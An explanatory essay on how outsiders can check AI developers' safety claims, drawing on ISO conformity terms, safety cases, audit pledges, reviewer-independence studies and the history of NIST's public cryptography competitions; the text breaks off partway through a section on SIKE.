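# Independent Public Scrutiny and Certification of AI Safety Claims

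## What is a safety claim, and who can check it?

Frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, test their own models and publish reports on the results. Independent scrutiny means that someone outside the company examines its safety claims and, where possible, the system itself. Other industries have long relied on outside checks. In *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (Kahn, 2026), Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher who now campaigns for AI audits, gives the example of vacuum cleaners, whose batteries independent laboratories test against fire-safety standards before anyone buys the machines. Brundage said in January 2026 that nobody was forcing AI developers to bring in outside experts.

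Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed with the White House that each would hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. The pledge is voluntary, and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, points out that it sets no deadline for the auditors to finish. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, found that the September accord behind the pledge does not define who may do the work or what independence requires. Two companies could therefore both keep the pledge with reviews of very different rigour. Desai runs a firm that sells such reviews, so she has an interest in strict entry rules, but anyone can see that the accord lacks these definitions.

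### From "our model is safe" to something checkable

A safety claim is a developer's statement that a system, or the way the developer builds and runs it, keeps a named harm below a named level. Many public statements about safety don't name a harm or a level. Suppose a company announces that its new model is safe. Nobody can check this, because no observation would contradict it. If the model gives a customer dangerous medical advice, the company can reply that it meant something else by "safe".

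Larkfield can repair the claim by specifying a harm, conditions, evidence and a threshold. The harm is Heron breaking into the computers that control a power grid. The conditions are that customers reach Heron only through Larkfield's own interface, with a misuse filter switched on, and that the claim lapses after six months or as soon as Larkfield retrains the model or alters the filter. As evidence, Larkfield will offer attempts by skilled testers, forty hours each, to get Heron to break into a simulated grid. The threshold is that fewer than 1 in 100 attempts succeed.

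An outsider can now evaluate the claim. If the testers make 300 independent attempts and all of them fail, they can be 95 per cent confident that the true success rate is below 1 per cent, since at a rate of exactly 1 per cent, 300 straight failures would happen only about one time in twenty (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). Thirty failed attempts would support a bound of only about 10 per cent. The outsider can also see what the claim leaves out. It gives a success rate per attempt but not per year, and if 500 equally skilled people try, a success rate of 1 per cent makes at least one success almost certain. The tests also used a simulated grid, so the results may not hold for a real one.

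However well a safety claim is drafted, an outsider cannot verify the part that predicts the future. *Conformity assessment* (2020), a vocabulary published by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), defines "verification" as confirming that a claim about past events or results is true, and "validation" as confirming only that a claim about a future use is plausible. An outsider can therefore verify that 300 attempts failed, but can only judge whether it is plausible that Heron will stay harmless for six months among strangers.

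### When failure in use comes too late

Most products get safer because their makers fix faults that appear in use. When a battery overheats in a few machines, the maker recalls the model and improves the next one. Carnahan and Phelps (2018) write in *ABC's of Conformity Assessment*, a guide from the US standards agency NIST, that a supplier's own word is generally enough when a faulty product would do little harm, when there are suitable penalties for selling one, or when someone can remove it from the market.

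A high-stakes design is one whose failure could do large, irreversible harm, so its makers cannot correct it by trial and error in use. A recall does not work if thieves have copied a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and penalties come only after the damage. A clean record is also weak evidence about rare disasters. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) gives an illustrative threshold that makes a system unacceptable if its yearly chance of causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths is one in ten million or higher. A system with a yearly chance of one in a thousand, ten thousand times that threshold, would still have about a 99% chance of getting through its first ten years without such a disaster.

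Harm can also build up gradually. *Low stakes alignment*, an essay on how to make AI systems do what people intend, considers a world with so many safeguards that no single decision by an AI matters much. It argues that things could still deteriorate through many small changes, none of which humans understand. Trial and error fails in this case for a different reason. People have time to correct the errors but don't recognise them.

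Developers still learn a good deal from small failures and near misses, but most of the checking of a high-stakes design has to happen before a major failure. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues observe in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that in many other industries, independent oversight began only after a major disaster.

### Developer, customer, third party

ISO classifies checks by who performs them. Larkfield's own tests of Heron are first-party checks. A hospital group that tests Heron before buying it performs a second-party check, because it has an interest as a user. ISO also puts consumer groups and some regulators in this class. A third-party check is performed by a person or organisation that is independent of the provider and has no interest as a user.

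Larkfield knows the most about Heron because it has the training data, the discarded versions and the staff who remember what went wrong. Brundage and colleagues give two reasons not to rely on the developer alone. Developers have a limited ability to foresee how outsiders will use or abuse a system, and the race to release it puts pressure on safety staff to narrow their questions or sign off early. The hospital isn't under that pressure and can refuse to buy Heron. It will ask whether Heron is safe on its wards, but it has little reason to pay to find out whether Heron can attack a power grid. An independent third party could investigate that question. In Brundage and colleagues' account, outsiders tend to have the credibility that the company lacks, but they often have too little access to reach an answer.

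The labels are less settled than ISO's definitions suggest. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024), a paper on AI audits in the European Union, classifies any contractor the developer pays as a second party and uses "third party" only for those with no contract, such as journalists, researchers and affected communities. *Outsider Oversight* (2022), a paper on American audit policy, uses "third-party auditor" for somebody engaged specifically to do the audit and, by convention, does not count the work of journalists and academics as an audit. The auditors that the six companies promised to hire would therefore be second parties under the 2024 paper's definitions but could be third parties under the 2022 paper's.

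ISO's own test is whether the organization being checked controls the checker. A consultant who acts on Larkfield's behalf and under its control is still doing a first-party check, even if the report carries another firm's name. This seems the most useful of the three tests because it focuses on who chose the questions and who could stop or soften the report. But it does not rule out financial conflicts of interest. ISO defines independence as freedom from another's control and impartiality as freedom from bias or conflicts of interest, so an auditor who hopes for next year's contract can be independent without being impartial.

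### One model, four kinds of checking

Evaluation, audit, certification and accreditation are different activities. Heron can be evaluated, audited and certified, while accreditation applies to the bodies that do the checking.

An evaluation measures something about the model. The 300 attempts on the simulated grid are an evaluation, and they produce a number without a judgment about whether that number is acceptable. Testers need only black-box access for this, meaning they can send inputs and read outputs. With white-box access, they could also inspect Heron's weights and internal workings, and might find out why the attempts failed.

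An audit compares claims or practices with requirements set in advance, usually in a published set called a standard. O'Keefe, Leung and Anderljung note in an essay on AI standards that private bodies in the United States write many of the safety standards that later enter the law, and that industry employees are heavily represented in those bodies. Suppose the standard requires Larkfield to test the version it sells and to report every attempt. The auditor might read the logs, interview the testers and find that they made 340 attempts, 40 of which the company left out. Or the auditor might find that the filter in the test was stricter than the one customers get. Further testing from outside could not have revealed either fact, which is why audits usually need non-public information.

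Certification is a formal statement by an authorised body, independent of Larkfield, that Heron meets the standard. The body issues a certificate after reviewing the test results and the audit report. If Larkfield issued the statement itself, ISO would call it a declaration. A certificate covers only what the standard covers. Carnahan and Phelps point out that a standard covering only a coffee pot's cord is no basis for confidence in the pot, because the heating element may be the dangerous part. Desai warns that customers may similarly mistake a favourable report of narrow scope for an endorsement of a whole AI system. Certificates can also go out of date. Certifiers of ordinary goods deal with this by repeating some of the checks at intervals, which is called surveillance. A coffee pot does not change after it leaves the factory, but companies alter AI systems constantly, and Brundage and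 colleagues expect some audit findings to become misleading within days or weeks.

In accreditation, another body examines the certifier or testing laboratory and formally recognises that it is competent and impartial enough for the task. The chain of checks on Larkfield's claim ends with this accreditation body. According to Carnahan and Phelps, accreditation bodies attest to their own compliance with the relevant ISO standard, though in some systems staff from similar bodies also assess one another.

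### Safety cases

No single test can show whether a frontier model is safe enough to release. Larkfield would have to explain why the simulated grid resembles a real one, why its testers are as good as determined attackers, and why nothing important will change in six months. Engineers set out such reasoning in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), and the practice has since spread to aviation, defence and other fields.

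Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into scope, objectives, arguments and evidence, and they sketch one for an imaginary frontier model.

- The scope covers the model and its circumstances: a trillion parameters, open to anyone with a free online account, with an AI monitor that flags suspected misuse to staff. It includes an allowance for later improvements, and once the model outgrows the allowance the developer must write a new case.
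- The objective is the threshold already mentioned, a yearly chance below one in ten million of an event with 1,000 or more deaths.
- The argument is that the model could not cause such an event even if it tried, because it lacks certain dangerous abilities.
- The evidence consists of test results, expert opinion on which abilities matter, and reports from outsiders who tried to make the model misbehave.

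They offer this as an illustration and do not claim that such a case would be sound. No test measures a chance of one in ten million, so the developer has to argue from "the model failed these tasks" to "a catastrophe is that unlikely", and a reviewer should examine that step most closely. The burden of proof is on the developer, so the system counts as unsafe until the developer makes a convincing argument. The case has to be about the outcome, so showing that the company followed good practice is not enough. Typically the developer writes the case, an internal or outside reviewer looks for faults in it, and then a board or a regulator decides.

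Feakins and colleagues, from the older field of safety engineering, think AI researchers have adopted the term "safety case" but left out much of what it involves. In safety engineering, a safety case starts with the first design decisions and continues until the system is retired. The cases proposed for frontier AI mostly concern the moment of release, and amount to a statement that the developer looked for problems and found none. They point out that aircraft are safe to fly because engineers made careful choices throughout development, and that test flights without a crash are only part of the proof. Without that history, a safety case can become "paper safety", a document that simply approves a decision already made.

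The criticism fits Heron well, since no one can tell from 300 failed attempts why they failed. It is less clear how far the remedy applies to AI, because people who train large models often cannot predict what a design choice will do, as an engine designer usually can. There is also little evidence that safety cases reduce accidents, even in industries that have used them for decades. Buhl and colleagues concede this, but add that most practitioners consider safety cases effective.

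### Open review and authorised checking

A safety case still needs a reviewer, and there are two established models for supplying one.

In open review, designers publish everything and invite anyone to try to break the design. Cryptographers work this way. For example, the US government chose the Advanced Encryption Standard, a cipher now used worldwide, through a public competition in which rival teams attacked one another's designs. Nobody has to trust a particular examiner, because anyone with the skill can repeat the work. But attackers need to see the full design, and their failure to break it is only weak evidence of security until many skilled people have spent years trying.

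In authorised checking, an approved body examines the product or the company against a standard and announces its conclusion. The design can stay secret and the work may take only weeks or months, which suits a company that guards its models and replaces them often. The public cannot repeat the examination, so its confidence depends on how much access the assessors had and whether the company could influence what they wrote. Because both vary widely between audits, Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to show how much confidence an audit deserves.

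## Why would outsiders find what the designers missed?

The usual argument is that outsiders can find flaws the designers missed because people misjudge their own work, even when they know it better than anyone else. Wei Dai, a programmer and cryptographer, applied this argument to AI in *How can we ensure that a Friendly AI team will be sane enough?* (2012). The Singularity Institute, a small American non-profit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), then hoped to develop "Friendly AI", meaning a very powerful AI whose goals would remain good for people. Its supporters could argue that nobody yet knew whether this was feasible, and that a team should investigate before anyone decided to go ahead or give up.

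Dai thought that even the investigation was risky. The team might be overconfident about the safety of its design. The sunk cost fallacy might make its members unwilling to abandon the theory they had developed. They might also become attached to their status as Friendly AI researchers. And if most of the team concluded that the project should stop, the others might leave with dangerous knowledge and start their own projects.

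Choosing better people may not solve this. One commenter saw a tension between picking people who understand the problem deeply and picking people who won't get attached to working on it. Others suggested changing how the team works by having a separate group judge feasibility, two groups argue for and against a design and perhaps swap sides, or testers whose only job is to find the designers' mistakes, as on one NASA software project. Another proposal was to copy the open review that cryptographers use, with dozens of competing teams, though the commenter who made it doubted that an organisation building Friendly AI would have enough people or money. According to a later comment, less careful rivals would also gain ground in the meantime.

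Open review would deal well with most of Dai's worries. A rival team has put no work into someone else's design and gains nothing by praising it. But publication gives any dangerous knowledge to everyone, which is worse than a few people taking it with them when they quit.

### Can a careful team check itself?

Carl Shulman, a researcher whom MIRI supported, thought that a good team could guard against its own errors by adopting very high standards of proof, recognising its own biases and abandoning any design that it could not show to be safe. He saw this ability to stop as one of the main reasons for organising a small team. Dai (2013) quoted Shulman in *Outside View(s) and MIRI's FAI Endgame* and asked how any team could meet such a standard. An AI design builds in answers to many philosophical questions, and some of those answers might become permanent. Philosophers have fully solved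 almost none of their major problems, so Dai saw little reason to expect that a small team would solve several correctly and know that it had.

Some readers replied that philosophy's record looks bad only because people reclassify a problem as science once someone has solved it. The answer in the thread was that people could generally check solutions to those problems by proof or experiment, which doesn't seem to be true of the philosophical questions in an AI design. Another participant doubted that a team has to settle deep philosophical questions at all, and argued that the important question is whether people would agree, after thinking for longer, that the AI had basically followed their wishes. That question is empirical, though hard to test. The reply was that "what security holes exist in this program" is also empirical and hard to test, and experience with such questions gives little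 reason for optimism.

The comparison with security holes also fits safety claims such as Larkfield's. Participants in the thread said that confidence in a philosophical idea can only grow slowly, as people keep trying to find holes in it and fail. They pointed out that the inventors of utilitarianism and Bayesian decision theory missed problems that others later found. Shulman's rule is a good one, but the team has to apply it with the same judgment that Dai distrusts. A team that wrongly believes it has shown its design to be safe will see no reason to abandon it.

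### Kerckhoffs's principle

Cryptographers learned to distrust self-assessment from a long history of broken ciphers. The security expert Bruce Schneier's maxim is that anyone, from a clueless amateur to the best cryptographer, can design a cipher that they cannot break. Designers who think of an attack change the design to stop it, so the attacks that still work are the ones they did not think of. In the early 1970s Phil Zimmermann, who later wrote the encryption program PGP, invented a scheme that he thought no intelligence agency could crack. Years later he found it in introductory textbooks as a homework exercise in simple codebreaking.

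Outsiders can attack a cipher properly only if they know how it works. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch linguist who taught in France, wrote that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy obtains a full description of it. Designers who follow this rule can let outsiders study the cipher, because only the key, a short piece of information, has to be secret. If the enemy learns the key, the users can easily choose another, whereas an army that relies on a secret machine may have to replace every machine after losing one.

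A cipher that obeys Kerckhoffs's principle loses little security when its designers publish it, so they can invite anyone to attack it. *Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* describes NIST's open approach, which began in the 1970s and enlists cryptographers worldwide to develop and vet its algorithms. The principle applies only partly to AI. A model has no key that users can change after a leak, and anyone who obtains the weights can run the model, so publishing it may do harm even if its safeguards are well designed.

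### Estimating what reviewers missed

If outsiders examine a design, someone still has to judge how many flaws they missed. Publishers can estimate how many errors remain in a text by giving it to two proofreaders, and a commenter on Dai's 2012 post suggested the same method for teams that check an AI design.

Suppose that two reviewers, A and B, separately examine Heron's misuse filter. A finds 30 flaws, B finds 24, and 18 of these are on both lists. B therefore found 18 of A's 30 flaws, or 60 per cent. If B is equally good at finding the flaws that A missed, B's 24 flaws are 60 per cent of all the flaws there are, and the total is 24 / 0.6 = 40. As a formula:

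estimated total = (flaws A found × flaws B found) / flaws both found = 30 × 24 / 18 = 40

Between them the reviewers have found 30 + 24 − 18 = 36 different flaws, so about 4 remain.

This works only if B is as good at finding the flaws A missed as the ones A found. Suppose the filter also has 20 subtle flaws that neither reviewer knows how to look for. Both lists and the estimate stay the same, but the true total is now 60, and 24 flaws remain.

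The estimate can be far too low even when the reviewers have some chance of finding every flaw. A filter might have 50 easy flaws, each of which a reviewer has a 90 per cent chance of finding, and 50 hard ones, where the chance is 10 per cent. Each reviewer would find about 50 flaws, and about 41 would be on both lists, nearly all of them easy. The estimated total would be 50 × 50 / 41, or about 61. The reviewers would have found about 59 flaws between them, so they would expect to have missed about 2, when they had missed about 41. Although neither copied from the other, their lists overlap because the same flaws are easy for both.

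Two identical lists may be weaker evidence that no errors are left than the commenter thought, because reviewers who learned from the same textbook and worked through the same checklist might find and miss the same errors. Conversely, if A tests the filter only in English and B tests it only in other languages, they will find few of the same flaws and the estimated total will be much too high.

### Twenty-seven programs for one task

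Software engineers had a practical reason to find out whether people who work separately make the same mistakes. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program from one specification, the programs run side by side, and a majority vote decides the output. If three programs fail independently, each in one case out of a thousand, two of them will fail together in about three cases out of a million. The Airbus A310 used a pair of separately written programs in the system that controls its slats and flaps.

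Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether programs written separately for the same task fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs to decide from radar data whether a simple anti-missile system should launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the work with one another. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before Knight and Leveson accepted it. They then ran all 27 on a million random cases and compared the results with those of an extensively tested reference program.

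The individual programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right in more than 99.9 per cent of cases. But two or more programs failed together in 1,255 cases, and the statistics in the paper imply that there would have been about 126 such cases if the programs had failed independently. In two cases, eight programs failed at once. About half of the faults involved more than one program, and students at both universities made the same mistakes.

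Many of the shared mistakes were subtle. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle they form is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is correct in theory but fails in borderline cases because computers round numbers. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) partly blames ambiguous specifications for such failures. Knight and Leveson did not think this explained their own result, because they had rewritten their specification after an earlier experiment exposed its problems.

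The programs were short and written by students, and Knight and Leveson warned that the result might not hold for other applications. Some advocates of N-version programming attacked the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of making inaccurate statements about it.

Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the same specification to AI coding agents from several companies. Of 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed the 200 tests. Two or more of these programs failed together in 429 of a million cases, when about 115 such failures were expected. The most common mistake was to use the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. Switching to a different agent did not help much. In 87 of 158 pairs of faulty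 programs from different agents, both programs failed on exactly the same inputs. A developer could have a dozen AI models review a design for little money, but this result suggests that the models may miss many of the same flaws.

Extra programs are less valuable when they share mistakes, but they still help. A commenter on Dai's 2012 post quoted a 1997 study by Hatton, who concluded from data on existing systems that several ordinary versions were significantly better than one exceptionally good one. When Ron and colleagues took a majority vote within every possible group of three programs, the average number of failures fell from 387 to 131 per million cases. Voting removed the mistakes that only one program in a group made and left those that two or three shared.

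These experiments tested people and AI agents on writing programs, not on reviewing them. Still, someone who would have made a certain mistake is probably less likely to notice it in another person's work. Reviewers have an advantage over voters, because one reviewer who can demonstrate a flaw is enough. In the 1986 experiment, at least 19 of the 27 programs were right in every case, so comparing all 27 outputs and investigating each disagreement would have caught every failure. Comparing only two or three programs could easily have missed some. It is therefore better to investigate a lone dissenter's report than to go with the majority.

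Nobody can measure how independent the checks are when failures are very rare. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments cannot justify assuming independence for software that must be extremely reliable. If two programs each fail in one case in a million and their failures are independent, they will fail together in one case in a trillion, and checking this would take trillions of tests.

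### Heartbleed

OpenSSL is a free software library that many websites use to encrypt their traffic. Anyone can read its source code. At the end of 2011 its developers added a feature called the heartbeat, which lets one computer check that another is still connected. The first computer sends a short message and its length, and the other sends the message back. The new code did not check that the length was correct. An attacker could send a few letters and give their length as about 64,000 characters. The server would return the letters along with whatever came next in its memory, which might include passwords or the site's private encryption keys.

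The programmer who wrote the feature containing the Heartbleed flaw missed it, and so did the colleague who reviewed the code. The faulty version came out in March 2012, and its developers did not learn of the flaw until April 2014, when by one estimate about half a million websites were vulnerable. Neel Mehta, a security engineer at Google, found it while going through the code line by line. At about the same time, a team at the Finnish company Codenomicon found it independently while improving its own testing tools.

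Programmers like to say that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow". Heartbleed does not really refute this, because too few people had looked at the OpenSSL code. The bug was a missing length check, a familiar kind of error that people found once they looked carefully. Companies all over the world depended on OpenSSL, but each could assume that somebody else had read the code. The project had one full-time employee and received about $2,000 a year in donations.

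### When extra reviewers help

If *n* reviewers each have an independent chance *p* of finding a particular flaw, the chance that all of them miss it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at 10 per cent, a single reviewer misses the flaw 90 per cent of the time, twenty reviewers all miss it about 12 per cent of the time, and fifty all miss it about 0.5 per cent of the time.

Only people who read the design count towards *n*. If fifty people have access but only two read it, the chance that both miss the flaw is 81 per cent.

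A reviewer's skill determines *p*. If reviewers don't know the kind of attack that would expose a flaw, *p* is close to zero, and even a thousand of them add almost nothing. A new method can therefore reveal weaknesses in designs that experts have studied for years. *Some thoughts about Anthropic's new cryptanalysis results* discusses two such attacks, both developed by Anthropic's AI model Claude Mythos. One is on HAWK, a digital signature scheme. The other improves on earlier attacks against a weakened version of the Advanced Encryption Standard, a cipher that cryptographers have been trying to break for more than 25 years and that remains unbroken in its full form.

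The formula also assumes that reviewers are independent, so a tenth reviewer with the same training and tools as the other nine adds much less than the formula predicts. Knight and Leveson noted that hardware designers look for ways all their backup systems could fail together and change the designs to prevent it, rather than relying on chance to make the systems different. A review's organiser could similarly choose people likely to have different blind spots.

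Incentives affect how many people read a design and how hard they try to break it. Cryptographers can make their reputations by breaking a well-known cipher, and a team in a public competition improves its own chances by breaking a rival's design. An auditor who hopes to be hired again next year has less reason to look hard for flaws.

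## How do public competitions choose cryptographic standards, and how well have they worked?

In a public standards competition, an agency publishes its requirements, invites anyone to submit a design, and gives outsiders time to attack the entries before it adopts any of them. NIST's 1997–2001 competition for the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) became the model for later ones. NIST needed to replace the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a cipher from 1977 whose keys had become too short. A DES key has 56 bits, so an attacker can find it by trying at most 2⁵⁶ (about 72 quadrillion) keys. In 1997 the owners of thousands of computers pooled them and found a key in 96 days. A year later a $250,000 machine found one in 56 hours.

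NIST also had to win back trust. Cryptographers had long suspected that the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence agency, had secretly weakened DES, and in the 1990s many of them rejected a new government cipher because its design was classified. Smid, the NIST official in charge of the project, writes in *Development of the Advanced Encryption Standard* (2021) that another cipher designed and evaluated inside the government would probably have met the same resistance. He is proud of the project and not a neutral source, but the reports NIST published at the time support most of his account.

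### Agreeing on the rules first

NIST announced the project on 2 January 1997. It published draft requirements and judging criteria for comment before asking for ciphers, and 73 people discussed the drafts at a workshop in April. The length of the DES key had caused twenty years of argument, and NIST wanted to avoid another such dispute. The participants settled on mandatory key lengths of 128 and 256 bits, and NIST later added 192. Few academic cryptographers had travelled to NIST's campus for the workshop, so NIST held its later meetings next to conferences they already attended.

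The formal call for entries followed in September. Each team had to supply a complete description of its cipher, working source code and its own analysis of known attacks. It also had to let everyone use the cipher royalty-free if it won. NIST would judge security first, then "cost", which included speed and memory, and then qualities such as flexibility and simplicity. NIST had no money to pay outside researchers, who could expect only the honour of winning or material for research papers. Smid and his colleagues did not know whether that would attract enough people.

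They also worried about the NSA. If it entered a cipher and won, people might think NIST had rigged the contest. If it used classified methods to find a weakness in a cipher, NIST might have to reject that cipher without saying why. NIST discussed this second problem with the NSA, found no good solution and went ahead. The NSA did not enter, and NIST never had to reject a cipher for a secret reason.

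### How ten of the fifteen candidates fell

NIST received 21 entries, of which six were incomplete. In August 1998 it presented the other 15 to about 200 cryptographers in California. The designers explained their ciphers, and audience members suggested attacks on the spot.

A cipher of this kind scrambles a block of data in the same way many times, mixing in a different piece of key material each time. Each repetition is called a round. More rounds usually make a cipher harder to attack, but also slower.

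Cryptographers call a cipher broken when someone finds an attack that takes much less work than trying every key, even if nobody could carry it out. MAGENTA, Deutsche Telekom's entry, shows how strict this standard is. Eli Biham, Alex Biryukov and Niels Ferguson found an attack that needed 2³³ blocks of known text and 2⁹⁷ steps of analysis. Trying every 128-bit key takes 2¹²⁷ attempts on average, so the attack cut the work by a factor of 2³⁰, or about a billion. A computer performing a trillion steps per second would still have needed five billion years. But attacks tend to improve, and NIST had other candidates without this flaw. Biham had helped design Serpent and Ferguson had helped design Twofish, both rival entries.

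Nechvatal, Barker and colleagues (1999), in *Status Report on the First Round of the Development*, describe serious attacks on four more candidates:

- An attacker could defeat LOKI97 with about 2⁵⁶ blocks of text.
- About one FROG key in a billion was weak, and an attack on those keys took roughly as much work as searching for a DES key.
- In the Hasty Pudding Cipher (HPC), one 128-bit key in 256 had about a billion equivalents that did the same job.
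- DEAL was no more secure with a 192-bit key than with a 128-bit one.

NIST checked the attacks on MAGENTA and LOKI97 itself and confirmed the equivalent keys in HPC. All five ciphers were also among the slowest, which made them easy to reject.

Five other candidates were eliminated even though nobody had seriously broken them. CAST-256 and SAFER+ were cautious, slow designs, and NIST thought Serpent was a better cipher of that type. CRYPTON and E2 resembled Rijndael and Twofish but seemed less secure and were generally slower. DFC came with mathematical proofs that it resisted certain attacks, but critics attacked a shortened version using methods the proofs did not cover.

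CRYPTON's designers offered a repaired version, but NIST refused it because the changes would have made much of the first round's analysis out of date. NIST also took the need for a security repair as a sign that a cipher might have other weaknesses. The decision was hard on CRYPTON, whose known flaw was minor, but if a team could keep changing its design, reviewers would always be analyzing an old version.

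At a meeting in Rome in March 1999, NIST asked participants which candidates should go forward. Rijndael got 77 votes in favour and one against, while LOKI97 got one in favour and 86 against. NIST treated the poll as unofficial, but the five finalists it chose that August were the ciphers with the most net support. They were MARS from IBM, RC6 from the American company RSA Laboratories, Rijndael from the Belgians Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen, Serpent from a team in Britain, Israel and Norway, and Twofish from an American team led by Bruce Schneier.

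The first round was less thorough than these results may suggest. Researchers submitted 28 papers for the Rome meeting, fewer than two per candidate, and some dealt with speed. Nechvatal and colleagues acknowledged that NIST had received no comments on the security of some candidates, so the lack of reported attacks on those ciphers was little evidence that they were secure.

### Security margin against speed

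With only five ciphers left, each received more attention. Researchers submitted 37 papers for the next meeting, in New York in April 2000, or more than seven per finalist. Attackers broke only versions of the finalists with fewer rounds. NIST used these results to estimate each cipher's security margin, the gap between the number of rounds in the full cipher and the most rounds anyone had broken. The table gives the figures from *Report on the Development of the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES)* (Nechvatal, Barker and colleagues, 2001).

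| Finalist | Rounds | Most rounds attacked | NIST's view of the margin | Speed in software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MARS | 32, of which 16 are simple mixing rounds | 21, including all the mixing rounds | High | Average |
| RC6 | 20 | 15 | Adequate | Fast, especially on 32-bit processors |
| Rijndael | 10, 12 or 14, depending on key length | 7, 7 or 9 | Adequate | Fast on nearly everything |
| Serpent | 32 | 9 | High | Slowest |
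| Twofish | 16 | 6 | High | Average, with mixed results |

These numbers do not rank the ciphers. One round of Rijndael or Serpent changes the whole block, while the other three ciphers need two rounds to do as much. The measure also puts a simple, widely studied cipher at a disadvantage, because analysts will probably break more of its rounds. Most of the attacks were also far from practical. The one on seven rounds of Rijndael with a 128-bit key needed the encrypted form of nearly every possible block of text. Nechvatal and colleagues wrote that judging the security of any unbroken cipher is "largely guesswork".

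Many cryptographers wanted Rijndael to have more rounds. At the New York meeting, someone asked a designer of each finalist which of the other ciphers he would favour. Rijmen, one of Rijndael's designers, chose RC6. The other four chose Rijndael, but only if it had at least 18 rounds. Increasing the rounds from 10 to 18 would have made the cipher take about 80 per cent longer to run. NIST kept the original number. Critics could not agree on how many rounds to add, engineers would have had to measure the cipher's speed again on every kind of machine, and Rijndael's designers thought the security margin was already sufficient.

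Once NIST had decided that all five ciphers were secure enough, it gave little credit for a larger security margin and chose mainly on performance. Rijndael was fast on everything from large computers to smart cards, and it needed very little memory. It also needed little extra computation to protect against power analysis, in which an attacker works out a key by measuring how much electricity a chip uses. In one study on a smart card, a protected version of Rijndael took 13,867 processor cycles, while Twofish, the next fastest, took 36,694.

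Serpent would have been the cautious choice, because its designers had used twice as many rounds as they thought necessary. NIST's decision has done no harm so far, as nobody has broken the full AES. But it depended on a guess about how much attacks would improve, and nobody could have shown in 2000 that the guess was right.

NIST also decided not to name a second winner or a backup. Manufacturers feared that customers would make them build every approved cipher into their products, and nobody could tell whether a backup would resist an attack that broke the winner.

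### Why the losers accepted the result

NIST announced its choice of Rijndael on 2 October 2000. The public then had 90 days to comment on a draft, and the final standard came out on 26 November 2001, according to NIST's project timeline, *AES Development*.

The losing teams had little reason to complain. They could comment on the criteria before anyone submitted a cipher, they saw the same published attacks and measurements as NIST, and they could read NIST's reasons in two long reports. Representatives of the other four finalists had already named Rijndael as their favourite among their rivals' ciphers, though only in a longer version. NIST did not call the other finalists insecure. Ronald Rivest, one of RC6's designers, later called the adoption of Rijndael "a major milestone in the history of cryptography".

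The choice of a foreign cipher also helped. Smid recalls a rumour in Europe that NIST would pick IBM's MARS because the company was American and had worked with the agency on DES. According to an article in Communications of the ACM, written before NIST chose the winner, the contest met with mistrust early on, but worries about the NSA's role and foreign participation had already faded. So the open process had probably won over many sceptics before they knew the result.

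### SHA-3

NIST used the same method to choose a new hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint. Finding two files with the same fingerprint should be practically impossible, but researchers had recently found ways to do this for some older hash functions. NIST wanted an alternative in case researchers extended the attacks to the functions it still recommended. It opened the competition in November 2007 and received 64 entries. In October 2012 it chose Keccak, whose four designers included Joan Daemen, and in August 2015 it published the standard, called SHA-3. Researchers did not extend the attacks as NIST had feared, so SHA-3 has served mainly as an alternative with a very different design.

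### The post-quantum competition

The next competition was a harder test of the method. A large enough quantum computer could break the public-key cryptography that people use to agree on secret keys online and to sign documents. In December 2016 NIST asked for replacements that would resist both quantum and ordinary computers, and it planned to choose several winners. Many entries relied on mathematics that cryptographers had studied much less than ciphers like AES.

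Sixty-nine entries met the requirements. Attackers broke some of them within days of publication. By 2023 they had broken nearly half, most of those during the first round, according to a count by the cryptographer Daniel J. Bernstein, who had his own designs in the contest. NIST reduced the field in 2019 and again in 2020, when it named seven finalists and eight alternates. At least two of those 15 were insecure, but attackers did not show this until 2022.

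### Rainbow

Rainbow, one of the seven finalists, was a method for signing documents. Its public key is a long list of quadratic equations. Forging a signature means solving them, which should be infeasible, but the owner of the secret key knows a hidden structure that makes them easy to solve.

Rainbow's designers proposed it in 2005. Beullens (2022) writes in *Breaking Rainbow Takes a Weekend on a Laptop* that progress in attacking it seemed to level off after 2008, until NIST's competition gave people a reason to try again. Beullens published better attacks in 2020. In *Response to Recent Paper by Ward Beullens* (2020), the Rainbow Team accepted that those attacks were sound but argued that they would need so much access to computer memory that Rainbow still met NIST's security levels.

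Fourteen months later, Beullens had an attack that recovered a secret key in an average of 53 hours on a standard laptop when used against the smallest version of Rainbow in the team's second-round submission. Larger versions would have taken longer to break, but the attack outperformed earlier ones against all of them, and NIST did not choose Rainbow.

Rainbow's designers had defended the scheme against the attacks that existed in 2020. Their reply may have been correct, but it could not show how much the attacks would improve. The lack of important new attacks in the years after 2008 is also weak evidence that Rainbow was secure, since such attacks appeared once people had a reason to look for them.

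### SIKE

SIKE was a method for two computers to agree on a secret key. It relied on isogenies, which are maps between elliptic curves. Each computer kept its map secret and published the curve that the map led to. For the method to work, each also had to publish what its map did to a few particular points. For years, nobody found a way to use this extra information against SIKE itself.

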